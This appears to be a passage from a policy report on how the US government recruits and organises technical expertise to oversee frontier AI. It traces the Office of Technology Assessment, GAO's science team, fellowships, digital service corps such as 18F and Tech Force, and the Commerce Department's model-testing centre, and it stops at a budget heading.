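In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Most of the people who knew the technology in detail worked for the Pentagon, the weapons laboratories or the contractors who hoped to build it. Congress therefore needed independent advice on a technology whose experts mostly had a stake in it, much as it does now with frontier AI.

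OTA first commissioned a short background paper from Ashton Carter, a former employee who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, on the edge of the Bay Area, and had full access to classified studies. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to guide national policy.

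The paper came out in April 1984, the day before a Senate hearing on the subject. It was ready in time partly because background papers did not need the board's approval. It cost $29,700, which was $300 less than OTA's director, John Gibbons, could spend without asking the board. Before the paper appeared, Senator Ted Stevens, the board's vice-chairman, had warned that by taking on such partisan subjects Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency. The Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging numerous errors. Gibbons asked three outside experts to review the paper and the department's criticisms, and all three advised him to let it stand. Warner objected that none of them was sympathetic to missile defence. Senator James McClure asked the FBI to investigate OTA over the possible release of secrets, but the FBI declined. Senator Orrin Hatch, a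 member of OTA's own board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the matter.

Congress nevertheless ordered another OTA study in a spending law for fiscal year 1986, this one on whether a missile defence could work and survive an attack. The report accompanying the law added a question about software. This time OTA used the full procedure. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) lists 18 panel members, including executives from Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos, and professors from MIT, Caltech and Queen's University in Canada. One of them, O'Dean Judd of Los Alamos, had become chief scientist of the SDI programme by the time the report came out. Another, the computer scientist David Parnas, had resigned from one of the programme's advisory panels in 1985 because he believed nobody could make its software trustworthy. More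 than 30 companies, laboratories and military offices let their staff share information with the small project team.

The software finding attracted the most attention. OTA observed that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair. Missile defence software would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war that nobody could stage as a test, against an enemy who would keep changing tactics. OTA concluded that the system had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90% of its performance, in its first real battle. The report also included the programme's reply that the armed forces had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either completely.

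OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987 and then spent months arguing with the Defense Department over what the public could read. The department never cleared the last three chapters, which covered how an enemy might evade or attack the system. OTA published the report without them in May 1988 and complained in the preface that the department's position "stifles rational public debate".

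The report gave legislators a technical judgement from people who were not asking them for money. It set out their choices, from accepting the programme's timetable to returning to the more modest research that had preceded it, without recommending any. The press made the findings simpler and harsher, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. Shuger's *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* suggested that OTA might already have defeated the programme. That is hard to prove, because research continued for years and the collapse of the Soviet Union soon did more than any report to weaken the case for a large missile defence. But OTA had put a specific objection about testing on the public record, and the programme's officials had to answer it.

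OTA's work lost it goodwill among Republicans. Senator Jesse Helms called its missile defence work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. The suspicion continued after the agency closed, and a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* described the belief that OTA had been biased as the main reason Republicans opposed bringing it back.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, recalls that their agenda, the Contract with America, singled out OTA. The saving was small, since OTA's $22 million was about 1.3% of the House's $1.7 billion legislative branch bill, based on figures in Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*.

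Representative Ron Packard, who was in charge of that bill, argued that OTA duplicated work other agencies could do. He named the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office. But he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that all these agencies also faced cuts. The House narrowly approved a Republican amendment that would have cut OTA's budget by about a third and moved it into the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm CRS, and Congress ultimately provided only enough money to close OTA.

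The most common complaint about OTA, from supporters and critics, was probably that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived after Congress had made the decision. The missile defence study took about twenty months to reach Congress in classified form, and the dispute with the Pentagon delayed the public version by another nine months. Carter's paper was on time, but it lacked the board's review and the broad advisory panel that would have helped protect OTA from charges of bias. OTA could probably have worked faster, but that would have made it easier to attack.

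Those charges predated the missile defence dispute. Representative Marjorie Holt had left the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the agency, while critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. OTA's budget kept growing after the dispute and peaked, adjusted for inflation, in 1992, which suggests that anger over missile defence was not decisive. But this evidence is limited, because Democrats controlled the House throughout those years and could protect the agency.

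The political scientist Bruce Bimber offers a better explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, which links the way experts behave to the institution they serve. An expert in the executive branch works for one president and can gain influence by helping that president win arguments. OTA worked for both parties, both chambers and dozens of committees, and it might need the support of any of them when Congress next voted on its budget. Neutrality was therefore its safest strategy, and it worked for a long time. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 project by two Washington think tanks that found OTA highly credible with both parties, largely because it avoided taking firm stands on policy.

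But neutrality also left OTA with few defenders. Its reports rarely gave any faction all it wanted, and Congress could pass a law without consulting it. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, produces cost estimates that Congress needs for its budget process. Bimber (1998) concludes in *The Death of an Agency* that Congress picked OTA to close because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. Closing it let the new majority show that it would abolish an agency, while losing almost no political support.

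Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) instead attributes the closure to "a political grudge". Resentment probably left fewer Republicans willing to defend OTA, but it doesn't explain why a Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed the amendment to save much of it, or why the prominent conservative Henry Hyde supported him. Bimber's account more easily explains both their support and Packard's praise for an agency he was closing. Neutrality still wasn't necessarily a mistake, because an agency that had openly taken sides on missile defence might not have lasted until 1995.

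### What GAO took over

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive OTA by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. GAO has taken on most of OTA's work instead.

GAO began its technology assessment work in 2002 with a $500,000 pilot study on using biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial recognition, at the border. It used a small version of OTA's panel method, consulting 35 outside experts at two meetings arranged through the National Academies. It then published only 16 technology assessments up to April 2020, about as many as OTA used to finish in a year.

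The pace increased after January 2019, when GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with Congress's encouragement. The team began with 49 people, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 in 2025. By then the team had published 32 assessments. It also produces two-page briefings in about three months and can advise legislators on a draft bill in as little as 24 hours, which addresses the old complaint about slowness.

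| | OTA | GAO's science and technology team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 190 in 1995 | 175 projected for 2025 |
| Money | Its own budget, about $22 million in 1995 | Part of GAO's budget, $812 million in 2025 |
| Full assessments | 15 to 20 a year in the early 1980s | Six in 2024 |
| Other work | Background papers, workshops, testimony | Audits of federal science programmes, short briefings, advice on bills |
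| Political supervision | Board of 12 legislators, half from each party | No separate board of legislators |
| Basis for technology assessment | The 1972 act | Mainly instructions in reports on spending bills |

GAO's team is nearly as large as OTA was, but it also audits federal programmes, so it has replaced less of OTA's work than its size suggests. Belonging to GAO gives the team some political protection, because legislators who want GAO to find waste and fraud have a reason to keep the agency even if they dislike a particular technology report. But GAO's leaders or Congress could shrink the team without the public vote that closing a separate agency would require.

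Congress asked for an outside opinion on these arrangements in 2018. The National Academy of Public Administration (2019), a nonprofit that advises governments on management, recommended expanding GAO's team and CRS's quick advisory work. It also proposed a new science adviser's office for Congress, which would help committees recruit specialists and watch for emerging issues. It did not evaluate whether to revive OTA. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, told legislators that reviving it would not be a terrible idea, but that Congress had chosen not to for 25 years and might not sustain it. His argument concerned political support and did not show that GAO did the job better. Thomas (2019) observed in *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* that the recommendation still made the campaign harder for OTA's supporters.

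The review had found gaps in short reports, individual advice, contact with outside experts and the search for emerging issues. GAO reported in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" these gaps, though it was assessing its own work. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told the Senate that GAO's appropriation had been flat since 2024 while its costs had risen. GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in 2025 and expected 3,353 in 2026. Even if Congress granted the 5.9% increase GAO requested for 2027, the number would fall to 3,210.

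GAO's technology work has also been at risk. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, an article advocating OTA's revival, warned that proposed cuts threatened about 2,200 GAO jobs and could end technology assessment there. Congress instead kept the 2026 appropriation at its 2025 level. However, the projection of 175 staff for the science team predates the latest reductions, and a GAO official told FedScoop in April 2026 that workforce changes had had "a strong impact" on the agency.

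### Fellows in Washington and Sacramento

Reports are useful only if someone in a legislator's office has the time and knowledge to apply them. The 2019 review found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. CRS can help with individual questions, but in recent years it has had only about 600 employees to cover all the subjects Congress deals with.

TechCongress, a nonprofit fellowship programme whose first fellows arrived in 2016, places technologists in the offices of members and committees of Congress for about a year. A fellow can read a developer's safety report the day it comes out, explain what a test result means and suggest questions for a hearing. Digital service programmes also bring in technologists for limited terms, but mostly to build and repair systems for executive agencies. A congressional fellow has to work in Washington, which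 can mean moving there, and usually earns much less than a frontier developer would pay. Outside donors cover much of the cost, so offices need to consider whether a donor has an interest in the laws the fellow works on.

A fellowship is also a much smaller commitment than the federal job described in the previous section. An engineer can try government for a year, and some fellows stay on as permanent staff. The weakness is turnover, since an office may lose its only technical specialist just as a bill reaches a vote. OTA, by contrast, kept a permanent core of analysts who could apply what they learned in one study to the next.

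California has a similar system much closer to the developers. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) is a nonprofit that universities set up after a 1988 resolution of the state legislature. Its partners include the University of California, Stanford, Caltech and several federal laboratories. Since 2009 it has placed scientists and engineers with doctorates in legislative offices in Sacramento for a year at a time. It also organises expert studies, such as a large review of hydraulic fracturing that a 2013 state law required. CCST worked with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on that review, so Bay Area experts could inform state policy without becoming state employees.

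Sacramento is about 90 miles from San Francisco, which makes it easier for CCST to find experts and for fellows to keep up with former colleagues. But fellows there have no more right to see unreleased models than fellows in Washington do.

### Advice without inspection

All these bodies can explain how a frontier AI system works, compare policies and point out weak claims. GAO has published assessments of how companies develop generative AI and of its effects on people and the environment. But an analyst needs test results to judge whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, not GAO's assessment team, runs a testing programme for frontier models. GAO has strong rights to see federal agencies' records but no general right to inspect a private developer.

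OTA had somewhat stronger formal powers. Executive agencies had to give it the information it asked for, and its board could subpoena documents and witnesses. A revived board could therefore try to obtain a developer's safety records. But the 1972 act bars OTA from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to rely on other people's evaluations of the developer's models.

Its advisory panels would also be harder to balance. In 1988 OTA could question defence contractors with the help of professors and government weapons scientists who knew the subject independently. A panel on frontier AI could include academics and third-party evaluators, but regardless of where it met, it would depend on employees of a handful of companies for many details of training and internal testing.

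Political support limited OTA more than any other constraint. Distance mattered little because experts could travel to a few meetings, and pay mattered less than in ordinary federal hiring because most of them kept their existing jobs. For GAO's team, the main obstacle to overseeing frontier developers is legal access, although its budget still depends on Congress, which closed OTA.

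## Digital service corps, from 18F to the US Tech Force

Digital service corps are government programmes that hire technologists outside the normal career track, usually for a few years, whereas OTA borrowed outside experts for a few days at a time. The federal government has run several since 2014, mostly to repair the websites and databases behind public services. Overseeing AI developers has been at most a small part of their work, but no other federal programmes have recruited so steadily from the technology industry.

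### The Digital Service and 18F

HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance site, failed at its launch in October 2013. Engineers from technology companies helped fix it, and in 2014 the Obama administration set up two organisations to do similar work. The US Digital Service, part of the Executive Office of the President, sent senior technologists to agencies whose systems were in trouble. 18F, named after its address at 18th and F Streets in Washington, was an in-house consultancy at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for other agencies. Agencies asked 18F for help and paid for its time.

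Both organisations hired people for fixed terms, normally two years and extendable to four, on ordinary federal pay up to the cap. Engineers could treat the job as a break from industry, and the government got people with recent skills. Both organisations lent their staff to other agencies in small teams, so an agency with one bad system could fix it without recruiting a whole technology department.

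The Digital Service also helped test a different way of choosing staff. Under the usual federal method, applicants rate their own skills on a questionnaire, and human resources staff compare their résumés with the job description. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, by a former White House budget official, calls the questionnaire "effectively worthless" for identifying technical talent. It cites a nationally known programmer whom the Defense Department at first rejected because the résumé described real expertise in the wrong words. Under the alternative, working specialists in the field read every résumé, then interview promising applicants or give them a coding exercise, while human resources staff make sure the process follows the law.

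Assessing applicants takes up a lot of specialists' time, and an agency must already have specialists to do it. A department with fifty good web engineers can use a few of them to choose the next one. Few agencies have anyone who has run a large evaluation of a frontier model, so most would have to borrow their assessors too.

The Digital Service had over 200 people before 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025). They worked on the Social Security website and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's system for tracking diseases. 18F was perhaps best known for helping the tax authority build a free website for filing returns (Eaves and Hartley, *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, 2025).

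### Reaching people outside Washington

The Digital Service was based in Washington. 18F also had offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, where GSA already had regional offices, and it let many employees work from home in other cities. An engineer in San Francisco could work with a designer in Chicago and a manager in Washington, meet the client by video, and travel when the team needed to watch people use the system.

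This arrangement suited software because colleagues can read and change the same code from anywhere. It is good evidence that a federal technology team can employ people in an AI hub without moving them, although it isn't clear how many of 18F's staff would have moved to Washington if required. Most model testing can also be done remotely. Classified work is harder to spread out because it has to happen in secure rooms.

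Later programmes have had less freedom over where their staff work. In January 2025 the new administration ordered federal employees back to their offices full-time. Hiring rules can also tie a post to a city. The Federation of American Scientists notes that when several agencies recruit from one list of approved candidates, an agency that advertised jobs in Washington can't easily use the list to fill a post in a field office. A government-wide search could therefore find a good tester in San Francisco whom the agency could hire only for a job in Washington.

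18F's main difficulty before 2025 was money. It was supposed to cover its costs by charging agencies, but GSA's inspector general reported in 2016 that it had lost about $32 million since its launch, partly because staff spent so much time on work no agency was paying for. An oversight body could hardly fund itself this way, because no agency would be the obvious customer for a test of a private company's model, and charging the developer would make the tester depend on the company it was testing.

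### How the Digital Service became DOGE and 18F closed

On 20 January 2025 President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk. About three weeks later an anonymous DOGE email account dismissed a designer and a third of the designer's colleagues, according to Fortune (2025). Then 21 more employees resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to dismantle critical public services.

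Fortune (2025) reported in an earlier article that only one of the 40 people dismissed was an engineer. The others were mainly designers, product managers, and human resources and contracting staff. A digital service also needs these people to find out what users want, buy what the team cannot build, and hire engineers.

WRTV's *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service* gives a starting figure of more than 160 employees, lower than Nextgov/FCW's, and says 79 dedicated employees remained on 14 March. The dismissals and the joint resignation account for 61 of the roughly 80 departures. Itir Cole, who had worked on health care software, resigned because she felt the takeover had turned nonpartisan experts into "a political vehicle". By December about 50 people were still working on modernisation projects, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's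 new 'Tech Force'* (2025).

18F closed more abruptly. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported that Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology division, emailed its staff at 1 a.m. on a Saturday in March 2025 to say that the office was "non-critical". About 90 people worked there. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reported that the official reason was an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting". Before the email, Musk had posted on X that the group had been "deleted".

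Former employees described their unfinished projects on a website they run under the name 18F. One team had spent three months interviewing people about approvals at the federal bureau that regulates alcohol and tobacco. The team had not finished its recommendations, so the bureau had to abandon the work or pay a contractor to start again.

Like OTA in 1995, 18F was small and little known to voters. But Congress closed OTA through a spending decision, whereas an official closed 18F with an email. Being so easy to close is a serious weakness for a body that might have to publish unwelcome findings about a powerful company. The Digital Service had even less protection. Its place in the president's office had helped it get agencies to cooperate, but also made it easy for a new president to take over.

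### The US Digital Corps

GSA's early-career fellowship, the US Digital Corps, survived. It opened in August 2021, and its first fellows started in June 2022. GSA employs them for two years on the lower professional grades of the General Schedule and lends them to other agencies. GSA (2024) announced that the program took 70 fellows from more than 2,000 applicants in 2024, and that more than 40 of the fellows would work on AI-related projects.

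Results from the U.S. Digital Corps look good. According to GSA, the 2022 cohort had a two-year retention rate of 97%. The programme's director reported that 71 people graduated in July 2026, the largest class so far, and that 87% of them, about 62 people, were staying in full-time government jobs (Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*). One graduate had rebuilt the public site of PubMed Central, the government's archive of biomedical papers, as the only engineer working on the part that users see. Two others had moved patient safety data on organ transplants from contractors' systems into the government's own.

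The 87% figure leaves out anyone who quit early, but it is still strong evidence against the idea that technologists who join for a fixed term nearly always leave. It is weaker evidence about retaining frontier experts, because a recent graduate can stay without giving up much, while the engineer in the earlier section would be turning down at least $320,000 a year.

### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a hiring campaign called the National AI Talent Surge. Agencies hired through their own vacancies and the existing corps, with no single term or salary, and could make temporary appointments of up to four years. By the end of March 2024 they had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" roles, according to the Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). The total reached about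 250 in the first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

The White House report listed three purposes. Some recruits would help agencies use AI, for example by testing a chatbot for a benefits office. Others would help write and enforce rules for AI, and a third group would build research infrastructure and oversee federal research. The hiring totals combine all three groups, so they don't show how many people the government hired to regulate AI.

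The programmes that the report describes in detail were mostly about using AI. The Department of Homeland Security was recruiting 50 technologists for an AI Corps to speed up air travel, strengthen border security and fight cyber threats and child abuse. The Digital Service was helping the same department with three trials of generative AI. "AI-enabling" roles also included product managers and technical recruiters. For regulatory work, the report mentions specialists in law, privacy and civil rights, who would be useful for checking whether an agency's software treats applicants fairly. Finding out whether a new model can plan a cyberattack takes different skills, which probably only a handful of the 250 had.

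Recruits also needed tools and data. In a survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, about half said they lacked the data, software or computing resources to build, test or audit AI, and about as many said there was no clear way to request them. The sample was small, but the finding suggests a problem that better hiring would not solve, because a skilled evaluator without computing time can do little more than read other people's test results.

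The established corps received nearly four times as many applications for AI jobs in the month after the order as in earlier periods. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by the end of fiscal year 2025 and said they currently needed another 350. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, months before the end of that fiscal year.

### Tech Force's first year

Nearly 20,000 technology employees left the government in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). Some would have left anyway, but the administration pushed many out. In December it announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two years. Most would be early in their careers, and experienced managers from technology companies would lead them. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*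 (Newhouse, 2026) notes that the Biden administration had used many of the same recruiting methods.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) runs the programme, but each agency employs and pays its own fellows. OPM saw this as the main difference from earlier corps, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM named most of the large departments as hosts, including Treasury, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, along with smaller bodies such as the Small Business Administration. It planned teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies. NASA got its own version in March 2026, and the Pentagon followed in June with one called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*).

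The advertised salary was $150,000 to $200,000. The top of that range is a little above the average tech wage in the Bay Area, so the pay is competitive for an ordinary engineer with a few years' experience. At the Commerce Department, which runs the federal centre that tests frontier models, *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) sets the usual grade at GS-14, which pays at most $187,093 in Washington, and allows extensions to four years in total. Applicants who pass a standard technical test go through a résumé check and then interviews, including technical ones. The department's bureaus choose from those who remain.

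Hiring was slow. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April. By May it had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work, and by June about 60 had. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that "just about 500 engineers" were working at agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the target of 1,000 after eleven months, and about one recruit for every forty technology employees who left in 2025. OPM says it will still meet the target.

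A shortage of applicants was not the main cause. In June, agencies could immediately hire any of 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including some from other programmes, Kupor (2026) told department heads in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding, the checks and paperwork between an offer and the first day. Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans preference had made hiring difficult. He then spent time on administrative leave because of the post.

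The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which OPM also ran centrally, had this problem earlier. About half of its finalists over ten years never got a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which gave them a reason to look elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists says agencies often don't trust tests they didn't design, so they screen everyone again, and some candidates take other jobs in the meantime. It proposes requiring agencies to commit funded posts before OPM advertises, then having them hold interviews and make offers at the same time.

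| Programme | Size | Usual term | Pay | Where people worked | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | Over 200 before 2025 | Two years, up to four | Federal scales, up to the cap | Based in Washington | Now the US DOGE Service; about 50 staff on modernisation in December 2025 |
| 18F | About 90 at closure | Two years, up to four | Federal scales, up to the cap | Washington, San Francisco, New York, Chicago and home | Closed in March 2025 |
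| US Digital Corps | 70 recruits in 2024 | Two years | Lower professional grades | Host agencies | 71 fellows graduated in July 2026 |
| AI Talent Surge | About 250 hires in its first year | Varied | Varied | Agencies across the government | Ended; order revoked in January 2025 |
| US Tech Force | About 500 at work | Two years, up to four at Commerce | $150,000 to $200,000 | Agencies across the government | Still hiring towards 1,000 |

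### Partner companies and their shares

About 20 companies supported Tech Force at its launch, and the number soon rose to around 30. They include several frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Google's public-sector business. FedScoop reported that later additions included Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, and Cognition AI, which makes coding agents. The companies offer training and mentoring and agree to consider fellows for jobs when their terms end. They also nominate their own employees, and OPM wanted more than 100 managers from them.

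These managers take unpaid leave, work full-time for the government and can then return to their old jobs. They don't have to sell their shares, but the stock they had not yet received was a difficulty. Many technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares in instalments as long as the employee stays. Employees who resign lose the rest, but those on leave may keep receiving shares while working for the government, which might break the ban on outside pay in 18 U.S.C. 209.

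Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this "an existential challenge" for the programme, since nearly anyone it wanted from industry would have such stock. OPM asked the Justice Department for an opinion. The department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) considers a hypothetical employee of "Company A", a large listed firm with many lines of business. In December 2024 the company gives him stock units that convert to shares in twelve quarterly instalments over three years. In January 2026 he starts a year in government, during which he receives four of the instalments.

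The opinion concludes that this is generally legal, because the law forbids such a payment only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between it and the government job. Company A promised the stock before anyone discussed Tech Force, and the employee would also receive it on any other kind of leave. The opinion also gives weight to how little he could do for Company A while in government, based on OPM's description of Tech Force jobs as discrete technology projects at GS-14 level, "not in policymaking positions", and its assumption that he would stay out of anything affecting the company.

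Those assumptions are reasonable for someone rebuilding a farm loan website but fit poorly if the same person joins a team that evaluates frontier models. A manager on leave from OpenAI who led such a team at Commerce's testing centre would have the same problem as the engineer with Anthropic shares. She would have to stay out of tests of her own company's models, and if her team gave a rival's model a harsh result, it would look suspicious even if it was right. The opinion did not consider the complications of start-ups paying in stock, so it gives less guidance for employees of younger companies.

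Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, objected to the arrangement even for ordinary technology work. He said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in that administration (Nextgov/FCW, *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026). Kupor replies that the old rules shut out most of the country's skilled workers. He has a point, because hardly anyone in mid-career will give up several years of stock for a two-year job. But the opinion removed only the section 209 obstacle. The separate law on financial conflicts, 18 U.S.C. 208, still applies, and Commerce requires a detailed check of each industry nominee's duties before appointment.

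Fellows who apply as members of the public have a milder version of the same problem. They may own no AI stock, but a partner company may be mentoring them and considering them for their next job. This is harmless when they are building a payments system, but if they were auditing those companies, outsiders would have reason to doubt their findings.

### Proposals for a reserve of experts

Two research groups have proposed going further and letting experts serve without leaving their jobs for years at a time. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, focuses mainly on emergencies. Published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy with two partner organisations, it describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years, including AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and the use of a model to design biological weapons. It found that the government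 has some capable teams, but that these are often small and overstretched, and that most of the relevant experts work elsewhere.

Security clearance is often the slowest step, taking two to six months or longer for an average new hire, according to the Institute for Law & AI. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would get clearances in advance. If someone used a new model to attack water companies, the government could call up members who understood that kind of model and show them classified evidence within days. The report also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which agencies would negotiate beforehand and activate only when they needed help.

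In its March 2026 brief, the America First Policy Institute is more concerned with everyday shortages. Its proposed Tech Force Reserve would use the part-time appointments of up to 130 days a year described earlier. The institute suggests starting the reserve at the Pentagon, with $100 million for pay and clearances. It would also give OPM $50 million to pay a third of each ordinary Tech Force fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows, that comes to $50,000 each, which might persuade some agencies to hire from the list sooner.

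The case for the emergency reserve is stronger, because nobody can recruit and clear a team in the middle of an attack. But conflicts of interest, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the obstacles to existing schemes, would limit both versions. The people who know a model best work for its developer, so if that model caused the emergency, the most useful reservists would also be the least independent. The government could still question them as company employees and use reservists from universities, national laboratories and third-party evaluators to judge their answers.

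Another objection to every programme in this section is that short terms leave no institutional memory. A testing team learns which tests give misleading results, how earlier models performed and which developer's explanations turned out to be wrong. Written records preserve some of this, but if the whole team changes every two years, new members may not know which records to look for, and a developer whose safety staff have stayed longer will know more about the history than the government does.

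Most recent graduates of the Digital Corps stayed, which shows that the loss is avoidable. Tech Force gives fellows no right to a permanent job. The Institute for Law & AI suggests giving fellows who finish their terms three years to apply for one without competing against the public. A House bill introduced in November 2026 would also speed up the move to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). A mixed staff like OTA's, with temporary researchers around a permanent core, might work better still.

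The government lost the knowledge behind 18F's unfinished project at the alcohol and tobacco bureau because the administration closed the office. Permanent posts for 18F's employees would not have saved the project.

### From repairing services to testing models

Parts of the digital service model would suit an overseer. Frontier methods change so quickly that regularly bringing in people from industry is an advantage, even if it reduces continuity somewhat. Having working specialists assess applicants would help a federal testing centre distinguish people who have run difficult evaluations from those who have only read about them. More than ten years ago, 18F already had staff in San Francisco and Washington working on the same projects.

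A digital service, though, works for agencies that want its help. The agencies 18F worked with had asked for its projects, gave the team access and benefited if the work went well. A frontier developer may gain some credibility from a government test, but it also risks a finding that delays a release. The developer can refuse to cooperate, and the digital service model provides no legal right to inspect its systems, because digital service teams rarely needed one.

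Bad work is also easier to spot in a public service than in a model evaluation. If a new benefits form crashes, applicants complain the same day. The Digital Corps fellows who redesigned FedRAMP's website held feedback sessions and then measured how long visitors stayed. A flaw in a model test may go unnoticed for months, so an evaluation team needs experienced people to check its methods before anyone relies on the result. A group of early-career fellows under a manager on leave from industry would struggle to do that alone.

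Software and data engineers could still do much of the work that supports evaluations and audits. Evaluators need software that runs a test thousands of times, secure storage for the results and someone to maintain both. Auditors need people who can search a developer's records and compare dates. Tech Force is hiring engineers who could do all of this, and Commerce's list of possible duties includes AI governance frameworks, but the programme's published projects concentrate on modernising old systems and helping agencies adopt AI. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Tech Force should add AI evaluation, partly because national security work of that kind would attract strong candidates. This seems right if the engineers support a permanent testing team and have no ties to the developers being tested.

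Loss of political support limited the digital service corps more than anything else. The Digital Service and 18F had solved much of the recruitment problem, and 18F had solved much of the distance problem, before the new administration took over the Digital Service and closed 18F. Tech Force has the president's backing for now, and its slow start is due more to agencies' hiring procedures than to pay or location. If it began to oversee frontier developers, its greatest weakness would be its lack of independence from the companies that help to staff it.

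## The federal centre that tests frontier models

Tech Force engineers mostly repair the government's own software. The federal employees whose main job is to evaluate frontier models work at CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that offered the job described earlier. The centre has had three names in three years. Its staff have done much the same testing throughout, but their superiors have changed who runs the centre, who supervises it and what it may publish.

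### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. NIST develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies, so the institute could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024. Their agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not require public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

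The institute also drew on experts the government already had. In November 2024 it formed the TRAINS Taskforce to bring together AI and national security specialists from several agencies (NIST, 2024). Some of the knowledge that frontier testing requires is easier to find in government than in an AI hub. For example, a weapons scientist at the Energy Department, unlike most people at a San Francisco developer, can judge whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear materials is dangerous.

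In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It also made the centre industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. The centre took its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

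CAISI lists its duties on its home page. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden backdoors in foreign ones and helps NIST develop voluntary standards. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last duty is in tension with its testing, because a centre that defends American developers abroad has some reason to want them to do well in its tests.

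The centre's access to models still depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to at least five. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. None of these companies has to give the centre a model or act on what it finds.

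### A budget of $10 million, $15 million or $55 million

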